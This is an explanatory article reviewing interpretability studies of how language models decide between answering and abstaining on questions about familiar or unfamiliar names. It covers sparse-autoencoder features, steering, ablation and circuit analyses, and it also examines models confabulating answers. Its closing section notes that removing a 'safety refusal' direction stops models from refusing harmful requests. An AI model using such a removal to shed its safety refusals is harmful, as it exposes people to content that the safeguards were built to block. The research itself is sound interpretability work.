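Researchers must decide what a probe should predict before training it, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't require that choice. It splits a model's hidden states into thousands of candidate features, and researchers then search for ones that track something of interest. *Do I Know This Entity?* used this method to find features in Google's Gemma 2 models that are active for familiar or unfamiliar names. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names made a chat model decline questions it would have answered, while strengthening those for familiar names made it invent answers to questions it would have declined. This suggested that a familiarity signal determines whether the model declines to answer, but later experiments have cast doubt on that conclusion.

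### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the hidden states of a language model. Its first half, the encoder, turns a hidden state x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the few that are not zero:

a(x) = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x ≈ a₁(x) d₁ + a₂(x) d₂ + a₃(x) d₃ + … + b_dec

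Each d is a direction in the hidden state and represents one candidate feature. The number in front of it, its activation, measures how strongly the feature is present. W_enc, b_enc, b_dec and the directions are learned in training. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. With a threshold of 3, for example, 2.5 becomes 0 and 3.5 stays the same.

Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

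‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ × (number of active features)

A sparse autoencoder is trained with two penalties, one for rebuilding the hidden state badly and one for using many features to do it. If this works as intended, the hidden state at "LeBron James" might be a sum of a few recognisable parts, such as basketball, the United States and a familiar name. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text where it is active.

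The equation also shows how to steer with a feature. Adding a multiple of d₁ to the hidden state has roughly the same effect as raising the first feature's activation.

An SAE can rebuild hidden states well without finding the features that the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. On real models, SAEs whose directions or activation patterns were partly random did about as well as fully trained ones. For example, they scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. A feature with a convincing label may therefore have no role in the model's behaviour, so researchers have to test each one.

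### Finding features that respond to names

*Do I Know This Entity?* took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It had the base versions of Gemma 2 complete sentences about several attributes of each, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". For players, the attributes were birthplace, birth date and teams. It counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and it discarded names with exactly one right answer.

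The researchers acknowledge that these labels are rough. A model can guess the country of an unfamiliar city from the sound of its name, or recognise a player and still get all three attributes wrong. The labels also don't distinguish recognising a name from recalling facts about it.

For each feature, the researchers then measured how often it was active at the last token of the name:

separation score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

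A feature that was active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.70. For features that detect unknown names, the score is the unknown percentage minus the known percentage. The researchers wanted features that work for any kind of name, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score among the four types. A feature for famous basketball players would rank low because its score for films would be near zero. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

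In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked best across all four types were also in the middle layers. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which the early layers gather information about a subject at the last token of its name.

The top unknown-name feature was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, on a song called "Turquoise Submarine" and on "Michael Joordan". The last is a famous name with an extra letter, so the feature seems to respond to the name as written, not to the person.

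Two further checks support the labels. The first used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-name feature was active on more of the titles than the known-name feature in all three models: 53% versus 6% in Gemma 2 2B, 55% versus 22% in Gemma 2 9B, and 76% versus 13% in Llama 3.1 8B. It still missed many titles, perhaps partly because new songs often reuse old ones.

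The second check tested whether the features only measure how predictable the text is, since the end of a famous name is easy to guess from its beginning. On ordinary web text, the correlation between a feature's activation and the token's probability was never above 0.07.

### Steering a chat model with these features

The researchers also tested the features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by asking it 100 questions about unknown names. While the model read each question, they added the unknown-name direction at the last token of the name and at the formatting tokens that follow the question. With a strength α between 400 and 550, the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. The model then abstained on almost every question, and it declined to answer a question about a well-known player.

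Steering with the known-name feature had a much smaller effect on the number of abstentions, but it did make the model give details about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-name feature increased abstention, but the known-name feature did not reduce it.

The replies don't change steadily as the steering gets stronger. Without steering, Gemma answered "Berlin" when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. At a strength of 200 it replied that it had no access to real-time information, and at 400 that it couldn't find any information about him. But at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it produced a stray instruction about baseball.

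The researchers also tried taking the direction away. They changed every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, so that nothing could be written along the unknown-name direction d (scaled to length 1):

W_new = W − W d dᵀ

Removing the direction sharply reduced abstention. This is better evidence than steering that the model uses the direction, because it doesn't involve adding a huge vector. But the removal applies at every layer and token, and it also deletes anything else the model represents along that direction, so it doesn't show that abstention depends on how active the feature is at the name.

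The SAEs were trained on the base model, but their features also affected the chat model. This suggests that later training teaches a model to abstain partly by connecting abstention to a familiarity signal it already has from pretraining. Anthropic has since found similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The unused familiarity signal in Pythia also fits this explanation.

### Effects on attention

In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers also identified attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that extract facts about a subject. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of them promoted words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA".

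Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced later heads' attention to the name, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. To check whether any large change to the model's activations would have the same effect, the researchers compared the average change in attention with the changes from steering with ten random features. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the name feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

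| Model | Known-name feature | Unknown-name feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-name feature mostly failed this test, though the second-best one passed 9 of 10 comparisons.

These results suggest how familiarity could affect recall. If a name is unfamiliar, later heads attend to it less and extract fewer facts from it. That could stop a model from finding an answer, but it doesn't explain why the model would then abstain instead of guessing.

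### A feature for uncertainty

Because a name feature can't show whether the model knows a particular fact, the same paper also looked for features that predict errors. The researchers used an older chat model, Gemma 2B, and read its hidden state just before the reply. They left out questions the model declined to answer, which removed nearly all the questions about players. They then selected the feature whose average activation differed most reliably between right and wrong answers about films, cities and songs.

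This feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active where information is missing, such as in news reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation or that a patient's condition was not disclosed. So the model may use the same representation for facts nobody has reported and facts it can't recall.

An AUROC of 0.732 is at the low end of the range for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes at the end of trivia questions, although the two studies used different models and questions. The subjects ranged from famous to obscure, so familiarity could explain some of this result too.

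### Values within the natural range

Steering this strong may reveal little about what a feature does in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026) examined this problem in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, using the same two features of Gemma 2 2B.

Che and Li first confirmed the original findings. On 800 new names, the known-name feature separated known from unknown with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-name feature with 0.745. Steering with the unknown-name feature at a strength of 400 raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions. They had another language model judge the replies, and it did not count a reply as an abstention if it also contained an answer. The original study counted abstentions by looking for set phrases, which would have put the steered figure at 92%.

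They then measured the feature's activation at the unknown names in their test. Without steering, it had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. The published steering raised it to about 118. So they set the feature to chosen values at only the last token of the name, and counted how often the model abstained on 400 other questions about unknown names.

| Unknown-name feature | Activation | Abstention |
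|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 4.8 (median) | 37.0% |
| High natural value | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Value reached by the published steering | 118 | 49.0% |

Setting the feature to a value that only about 5% of unknown names reach raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). The change in the feature's value was more than twice the average difference between known and unknown names that Che and Li found in a later test.

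Even at the extreme value, editing the name alone added only 12 points, compared with 46 points for the published method, which also edits the tokens that follow. Most of the published effect therefore seems to come from editing those later tokens, where a large change may affect the reply more directly.

The attention experiments used weaker steering, with a strength of 100 in Gemma. Based on Che and Li's measurements, this would raise the unknown-name feature's activation by about 28, bringing it to roughly the top of its natural range for a typical unknown name. The effect on attention may therefore be closer to what the feature does in ordinary use, though the test is still an extreme case.

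Che and Li tested the known-name feature by giving the same subject two names. The video game Battlefield Play4Free, for example, also goes by the rare abbreviation BFP4F. On 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the feature's value. They then kept the rare name in the question but copied in the whole hidden state from the common name. This raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the copied hidden state contained nearly everything that made the common name useful. Copying in only the value of the known-name feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

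### Exchanging values between matched questions

Another way to stay within the natural range is to copy a feature's value from one real question to another. Che and Li matched 148 questions about known names with questions of the same type about unknown names. Gemma abstained on 45 of the first group and 86 of the second. They called this difference of 41 the natural contrast and measured how much of it each feature could account for.

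Installation copies the value from the unknown name into the question about the known name. If the feature's value were enough to cause the extra abstentions, the model would now abstain on 86 of the known names too. Removal copies the value from the known name into the question about the unknown name. If the extra abstentions depended entirely on the feature, they would fall from 86 to 45. With A for the number of abstentions:

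installation = (A for known names with copied values − A for known names) / natural contrast

removal = (A for unknown names − A for unknown names with copied values) / natural contrast

Installing the unknown-name feature raised abstentions from 45 to 50, or 0.12 of the natural contrast of 41 abstentions (86 minus 45). Setting the known-name feature to the low values it takes on unknown names raised abstentions from 45 to 47, or 0.05 of the contrast. Removal lowered abstentions from 86 to 83 for the unknown-name feature (0.07) and from 86 to 78 for the known-name feature (0.20).

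None of these effects clearly differs from zero, but the sample is small (148 pairs), and the 95% intervals extend to 0.34 for installing the unknown-name feature and 0.39 for removing the known-name feature. The experiment therefore rules out either feature accounting for most of the difference in abstention, but each could still make a modest contribution.

A third test, rescue, checks whether an effect passes through a feature. Che and Li edit an earlier layer so that the model abstains less on unknown names. Then, in a later layer, they restore the feature to its original value while leaving the earlier edit in place. The score is the share of lost abstentions that this recovers. They did not run this test on the two single features.

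The tests were also applied to grammar, to confirm that they can detect a representation that a model does use. Pythia-70M, a very small model, has to choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". An earlier study had identified 147 features that contribute to this choice. Together they scored 0.95 for installation, 0.95 for removal and 0.88 for rescue. The tests can therefore give high scores, but the comparison favors grammar because it sets 147 features at six places in the model against one name feature at one place.

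### Opposite patterns in Llama and Gemma

The weak results could mean that familiarity has little to do with abstention, or that a single SAE feature captures familiarity poorly. To find out which, Che and Li tested a direction computed without an SAE, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names at layer 15. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built their probe in much the same way from right and wrong answers.

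| Tested in the chat model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-name feature | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Gemma, known-name feature | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Gemma, known–unknown direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, known–unknown direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Llama normally abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known names and 299 of 400 about unknown ones. Giving the direction its natural values from unknown names raised abstentions on known names to 280, almost the normal level for unknown names. Removing the direction had little effect, lowering abstentions on unknown names from 299 to 287. In the rescue test, the earlier edit cut abstentions to 249, and restoring the direction raised them only to 262.

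Gemma showed the reverse. Removal eliminated most of the contrast, while installation produced only about a quarter of it.

Llama's pattern could arise if the model has several signals of unfamiliarity and any one of them is enough to cause abstention. Adding one signal would then make the model abstain, but removing one would not stop it from abstaining because the others would remain. Gemma's pattern could arise if several signals must be present together, so that removing one prevents abstention but adding one is not enough. Che and Li's data don't establish either explanation, but redundant signals would not be surprising, since Hochman and colleagues found that most facts have at least one backup route in models of this size.

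Editing a single token may also understate how much a model uses a direction. Che and Li found this with another direction, which controls whether Gemma follows an instruction to refuse. Setting it to zero at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. The original study removed the unknown-name direction throughout the model, which may be why it found a large drop in abstention and Che and Li found almost none.

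There is reasonable evidence that something like familiarity affects abstention in both models, but Che and Li's results undermine the claim that one SAE feature at the name is responsible.

### Detecting invented names without controlling the reply

Other researchers have found the same gap between detecting unfamiliar names and changing how the model responds to them. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented subjects, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. A linear probe on the hidden states separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards (AUROC 1.000). Yet the model made up answers about roughly 70% of the invented subjects.

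Perfect detection is less impressive here than it sounds, because invented names like "Norlandia" are unusual strings. The length of the model's initial vector for a name, before any layer has processed it, already separated real from invented names with 83% accuracy. But a single attention head also distinguished common from obscure real names with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests that the model's hidden states reflect familiarity as well.

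Directions that detected invented names were poor at changing the model's replies. The difference between the average hidden states for invented and real names separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model decline fewer questions, not more. One SAE feature was active on 88% of invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change the number of refusals.

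Galeone and colleagues had more success with a direction built from the model's output weights, which convert the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Their direction favours cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". Adding it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% without causing any refusals on the 50 real questions. Rotating it 15 degrees towards a similar direction for refusal words worked better in a harder test, where refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly declined only 1 of 55 real questions.

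The rotation may not have been responsible. In a smaller test with 20 invented names, refusals reached 85% without rotation and 90% with it. A direction made of cautious opening words could also produce cautious replies without any link to familiarity.

The paper's main evidence for the gap is that the directions for cautious words and for refusal words have a cosine similarity of only 0.12, or an angle of about 83 degrees. Three other models gave values from 0.13 to 0.20. But the cosine depends heavily on which words the researchers chose. Both directions give "I" a positive weight and "The" a negative one, but they give "It" opposite signs. If the vectors for different words were unrelated and equally long, that overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.11. The similar values across models may therefore reflect the shared word lists more than anything the models have in common.

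The researchers acknowledge that the angle doesn't predict behaviour either. Llama 3.2 1B has a cosine of 0.20, close to Gemma's, but declined every question about an invented name. The failed steering attempts are more informative than the angle, though most of the tests used only 20 to 55 questions per condition.

### A replication in a larger model

Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for name features in Qwen3.6-27B, a model trained to reason before answering and more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best SAE feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. A linear probe reached 0.887, but the difference was not statistically significant. So these SAE features also exist in a newer, larger model, but they don't detect unknown names better than a probe does. Their main advantage is that researchers can inspect what each one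 responds to.

Steering with the single best feature did not make the model's abstentions better match what it knew. Switching off 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the total, had a far larger effect than switching off 200 random ones. This comparison suggested that the features could be used to control abstention.

On names labelled as known, the intervention raised the share of wrong answers from 62% to 77% and lowered that of right answers from 8% to zero. The remaining replies, presumably mostly abstentions, fell from 30% to 23%. Vicentino concludes that the intervention caused confabulation and did not improve the model's judgment about when to answer. It may also have damaged recall, since the right answers disappeared. Counting only abstentions could have made this look like control over a useful signal.

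### Steering towards correct answers

If a direction distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, steering along it might correct the wrong ones. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection Without Correction*, using 500 trivia questions and seven models ranging from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B. They trained probes to predict errors, then added the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers just before the model began its reply. They steered in both directions along this vector, at strengths of up to three standard deviations.

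Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any model. Changing the layer or sampling the answers at random made no difference.

This result is weaker than it first appears. If a model hasn't stored a fact, steering it towards correctness in general can't supply that fact. At most, steering could make the model abstain in such cases, and the study did not measure abstention. The study also steered at only one layer and one token at a time, and its probes were weak, with a best AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73 depending on the model.

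Still, some of these errors should have been recoverable, since Kim et al. and Gekhman et al. both found that models store answers they don't normally give. If the direction had strengthened recall even slightly, it should have corrected at least a few errors. The result suggests that the probe detected a sign of likely failure that didn't cause the failure.

### Familiar names and wrong answers

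Researchers have found features that distinguish known from unknown names in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and the features also work on names that weren't used to select them. But *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) shows that recognizing a name does not guarantee a right answer. The paper studied Bielik, a family of Polish models. A measure called activation dispersion, which requires no labels, separated famous from obscure real athletes with an AUROC of at least 0.971, even in the smallest model. Yet by a strict standard, that model, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered correctly about none of the study's 42 known names, and the 11-billion-parameter model answered correctly about 19.

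Nobody has shown that a single name feature causes a model to abstain in ordinary use. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) warns more generally that the inputs that activate a feature don't necessarily reveal its effect on the output. A fairer test would swap the natural values of many name features at once and at several tokens, as Che and Li did across six layers for the 147 grammar features. It would also need to check whether the model's answers stayed correct, because Vicentino's experiment shows that switching off a large group of features can change how often a model answers while making the answers worse.

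## Circuits that decide between answering and abstaining

A group of features working together may decide whether a model abstains, even if no single name feature does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found such a group in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model that declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays. Abstention seems to be Haiku's default, and signals of knowledge suppress it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe what looks like the opposite in ten open models, where the push towards answering builds up first and the push towards abstaining comes late and is often too weak to prevent an answer.

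### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace the steps between a prompt and a reply. To make one, researchers first train a replacement model that imitates the original but uses features in place of its MLPs. The replacement model for Haiku has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. These features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but they predict what the MLPs add to the hidden state instead of reconstructing the hidden state itself. The replacement model copies the original's attention patterns for the prompt and includes error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The researchers then calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the activations of later features and the score of one chosen output token. They discard the features with little influence and group similar ones by hand, which leaves a diagram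 small enough to read.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers turn groups of features up or down in Haiku itself and check whether the reply changes as the graph predicts. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

### The default refusal pathway

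When a user asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, sports features push it towards naming a sport, while other features push it towards "I apologize". Lindsey and colleagues call the latter "can't answer" features because they are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. For Batkin, the "can't answer" features outweigh the sports features.

Features that respond to the chat format, whatever the user asks, partly activate the features that promote abstention. This is why the researchers describe abstention as the default. "Unknown name" features also activate them, and these respond to the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and to a general feature for first names. A name therefore seems to count as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

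When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The Jordan features also promote the answer "Basketball", and the word "sport" in the question promotes sports in general. The second effect requires no knowledge of the person, which may explain why Haiku names a random sport for Batkin when the researchers suppress its abstention.

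The researchers also asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team. Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Two "unknown name" features were active, and none of the "known answer" features were. When they asked about Andrej Karpathy, a better-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active again, but more weakly. Haiku apparently recognised Karpathy's name, and that was enough to suppress abstention even though it didn't have the answer.

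The table lists the main interventions.

| Question | Change to Haiku's features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known entity" and "known answer" turned up | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" turned down | Sometimes gives an uncertain word, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" turned up | Does not abstain |
| A paper by Batson | "Known answer" turned up | Makes up an answer, with a stronger effect at higher settings |
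| A paper by Karpathy | "Known entity" and "known answer" turned down a lot | Abstains |

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, reports that turning down the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features also makes Haiku invent a sport for Batkin.

### How far the evidence goes

Most of these results fit the proposed pathway, but the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' ordinary activity, so Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li kept the name features in Gemma within their natural range and found that very strong steering had exaggerated the features' role. Nobody has reported a similar check for Haiku.

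The researchers were surprised that they couldn't make Haiku abstain on Jordan. The result may still be consistent with the pathway, because the "known answer" features also suppress the "can't answer" features directly, and an added signal of unfamiliarity may not overcome that suppression. But it means the "unknown name" features alone don't determine whether Haiku abstains.

The Karpathy experiment shows that Haiku relied on the "known" features to answer, but not that these features caused the mistake, since turning them down would probably discourage a correct answer too, as it sometimes did for Jordan. A better test would compare the features' strength across many right and wrong answers about familiar people. If they were consistently weaker for the wrong answers, as they were for Karpathy, their strength might help detect confabulations.

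Anthropic attributes such errors to the model recognising a name but knowing nothing else about the person. That doesn't quite fit this case, because Haiku named a paper from Karpathy's field, so it knew something about him but apparently not the title of a paper he had written. Lindsey and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the mechanism may simply estimate what the model is likely to know, based on who or what the question mentions. On that reading, a "known answer" feature represents familiarity, despite its name.

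The claim that abstention is the default also rests on a small number of graphs. The same paper reports a more direct test of a different set of features, in a model trained to have a hidden goal. One of those features was active on all 100 short prompts in the chat format, but on only one of them without it. Running the same test on the "can't answer" features would show whether they are active for almost any request.

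### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues studied models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families: Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi. They measured each model's preference just before it wrote the first token of its reply. Seventeen tokens count as the start of an abstention, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unknown". Every other token counts as the start of an answer. The logit margin compares the best-scoring token of each kind:

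Δ = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token

A positive margin means the model favors answering. The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases.

Each attention head and each MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the margin is also a sum of their separate contributions:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

v_k = (u_answer − u_abstain) · c_k

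Here c_k is what component k adds to the last token's hidden state. The vectors u_answer and u_abstain are the output weights that turn the hidden state into scores for the two tokens, and κ collects a few terms that belong to no component. A positive v_k favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining. (The sum is exact only if the final rescaling of the hidden state stays fixed.)

In one example, Llama 3.2 3B had to say whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The model answered yes. The margin was +7.94, and the MLP in layer 19 alone contributed +8.27. The benchmark counts the answer as an error because it treats the question as an open research problem, but "yes" is a reasonable reply and hardly a confabulation.

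The other three question sets also differ from the questions about Batkin and Karpathy. One covers things that nobody knows, such as unsolved problems and future events. The other two supply a text that lacks the information needed to answer. None specifically tests whether a model can detect that it hasn't stored a fact that people know.

#### Errors in both directions

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about whether a question is answerable but often fail to act on it.

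The models also made the opposite mistake, with the margin favouring abstaining on about 29% of the answerable questions, averaged across the ten models. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate on the questions that require combining several documents, at 74%, and it answered fewer than 2% of the unanswerable questions in that set. So a weak push towards abstaining can't fully explain the models' errors. The models separate the two kinds of question imperfectly, and many lean too far towards abstaining on some question sets.

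#### Finding the components

To find the components that matter, the researchers gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, adding pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. They classified components whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close as commitment-promoting, and those whose gates stayed closed despite pressure to open as abstention-promoting.

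Together, these components make up the commit-abstain circuit, which contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's attention heads and MLPs (median 5.2%). The researchers repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept only components that received the same label at least eight times.

The labels depend on the difference between the two kinds of question, not on which reply the component favours, so they are easy to misread. The first row below is an example from the paper, and the second follows from the same rule.

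| Component | Contribution on answerable questions | Contribution on unanswerable questions | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours answering, especially when it shouldn't | +0.3 | +1.5 | Abstention-promoting |
| Favours abstaining only when it should | 0 | −2.0 | Commitment-promoting |

This could explain why removing the commitment-promoting components made models answer more often, when it should have made them abstain more often. The researchers call this result counterintuitive. The removal switched 31.7% of all questions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, possibly because some of the removed components detected unanswerable questions. It also lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.069 when the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen components.

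Damage to the model could also explain the result. Any token outside the list of seventeen counts as an answer, so a model that could no longer write a sensible reply would be counted as answering.

Strengthening the components produced effects that matched their labels more closely. Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting components by up to three reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 21% of answerable questions but raised wrongful answers from 30% to 42% of unanswerable ones. Strengthening the abstention-promoting components lowered wrongful answers to 20% and raised wrongful abstentions to 42%.

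With much larger multipliers, the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but the abstention-promoting ones never eliminated wrongful answers. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the push to abstain is inherently too weak. But in Qwen 3.5 4B, tripling the abstention-promoting outputs cut wrongful answers from 38% to 15%, while multiplying them by 100 returned the rate to 38%. Multiplying by 100 may just make the model produce arbitrary tokens, which nearly always count as answers.

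#### Early commitment and late correction

The evidence on timing is better, because part of it doesn't depend on the labels. The researchers added up the contributions to the margin layer by layer. For both correct abstentions and wrong answers, the running total increasingly favoured answering through about the first 80% of the layers. It then fell sharply when the model abstained. When the model answered wrongly, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to change the outcome.

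A second example shows that the rest of the model can also override the circuit. Ministral 3B was given a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and was asked whose key figures had returned to parliament. The 20 largest contributions from the circuit added up to −5.22, which clearly favoured abstaining. The full margin was +1.37 in favour of answering, so everything else must have added about 6.6.

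#### A policy trained on the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to decide whether to abstain, based on the separate contributions of the circuit's components. Averaged over the ten models and three question sets, its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the language model's own margin. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

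| | Model's own margin | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| Answerable questions declined | 32.0% | 12.7% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 29.6% | about 24.5% |

Most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions. The policy abstained on only a few more of the unanswerable ones, although wrongful answers motivated the study.

The gain also varied between question sets. The share of right decisions rose from 71% to 92% on the set that includes unsolved problems and future events, but by only 7 or 8 points on the two sets where the model has to check a supplied text. Part of the larger gain may come from recognising questions about unsolved problems and future events by their wording.

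A classifier trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin, so the procedure found unusually informative components. But HaMI, an existing detector trained on the hidden states of the model's whole response, was correct about 79% of the time, so the circuit's practical advantage over ordinary probing is about 2 points on average. On two question sets not used in training, the policy still improved on the margin by 6.9 points.

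### Is abstention the default or a late correction?

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. "Default" means what a model does without evidence that it knows the answer, while "late" refers to the layer at which the output scores begin to favour abstention. A default could easily have no visible effect on those scores until the last few layers.

This is likely because Nguyen and colleagues count only what a component adds directly to the scores of the answering and abstaining tokens. If a feature in a middle layer represents an unfamiliar name, and a later component responds to it by promoting "Unfortunately", their method attributes the whole effect to the later component. An attribution graph would include both steps, so it can show the same process starting earlier.

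The error rate also depends on the choice of questions. In Haiku, familiar names suppress abstention. A pathway like this should therefore make errors when a question about a well-known subject has no answer, or when the answer is missing from the supplied text. Nguyen and colleagues tested many such questions, and the 27% error rate they found is compatible with a default of abstaining that familiar subjects switch off too easily.

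Still, some of the difference between the models is probably real. Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B 153 obscure questions whose answers were probably in its training data. It got about two thirds of them wrong and never abstained. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. Answering looks like the default in this small model, and a recent date seems to trigger most abstentions. Developers choose different examples of abstention for later training, so there is little reason to expect the same default in every model.

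Kazei's steering experiments also suggest that the late signal controls how a reply begins more than what the model knows. Pushing Qwen's hidden state away from abstention turned most abstentions into confabulations but left correct answers intact. Pushing it the other way made almost every reply open like an abstention, usually with "As", but only about a third went on to abstain, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Writing the opening word for the model, without changing its hidden state, produced abstentions at the same rate.

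Without an intervention, the first token predicts the full reply very well, but an intervention can change the first token without changing the rest. This is a problem for experiments that measure only the first token. Nguyen and colleagues measured how their interventions changed the margin, so the effects on complete replies may be smaller.

### Does abstention share machinery with safety refusal?

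Models often begin a reply with the same words whether they lack a fact or are refusing a request. Haiku, for example, starts both kinds of reply with "I apologize". If one mechanism produces both, training a model to refuse harmful requests could also make it abstain more often, and an attack that removes its safety refusals could make it confabulate.

Researchers usually compare safety refusal with abstention by computing a direction for each from the difference between average hidden states. For safety refusal, they contrast harmful requests with harmless ones. For abstention, they contrast questions the model should decline for lack of knowledge with questions it can answer. In earlier work, Arditi and colleagues found that removing the safety direction stops many models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it makes them refuse harmless ones.

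#### Conflicting measurements

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a large overlap between abstention and safety refusal. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might contain requests for the phone numbers of a fictional person, a real person whose number is private, and two targets for which an answer would be fine. In six models, the directions for the two behaviors had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79.

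Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, also used matched prompts but found a similarity of only 0.19. For their knowledge questions, they took ordinary factual ones, such as who wrote a novel, and replaced the real title with a fictional one. Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, found even less overlap in Llama 3.1 8B. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied maths and code questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, and found that the direction that identifies them is nearly perpendicular to the safety direction.

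| Study | Reason to abstain | Models | Cosine similarity with the safety direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Fictional or unsupported subject, in a sensitive type of request | Versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Itai and colleagues | Fictional subject, in an ordinary question | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 |
| Aaliyan | Missing knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |
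| Du and Hu | No valid answer exists | 11 models, 1.7 to 70 billion parameters | 0.09 on average |

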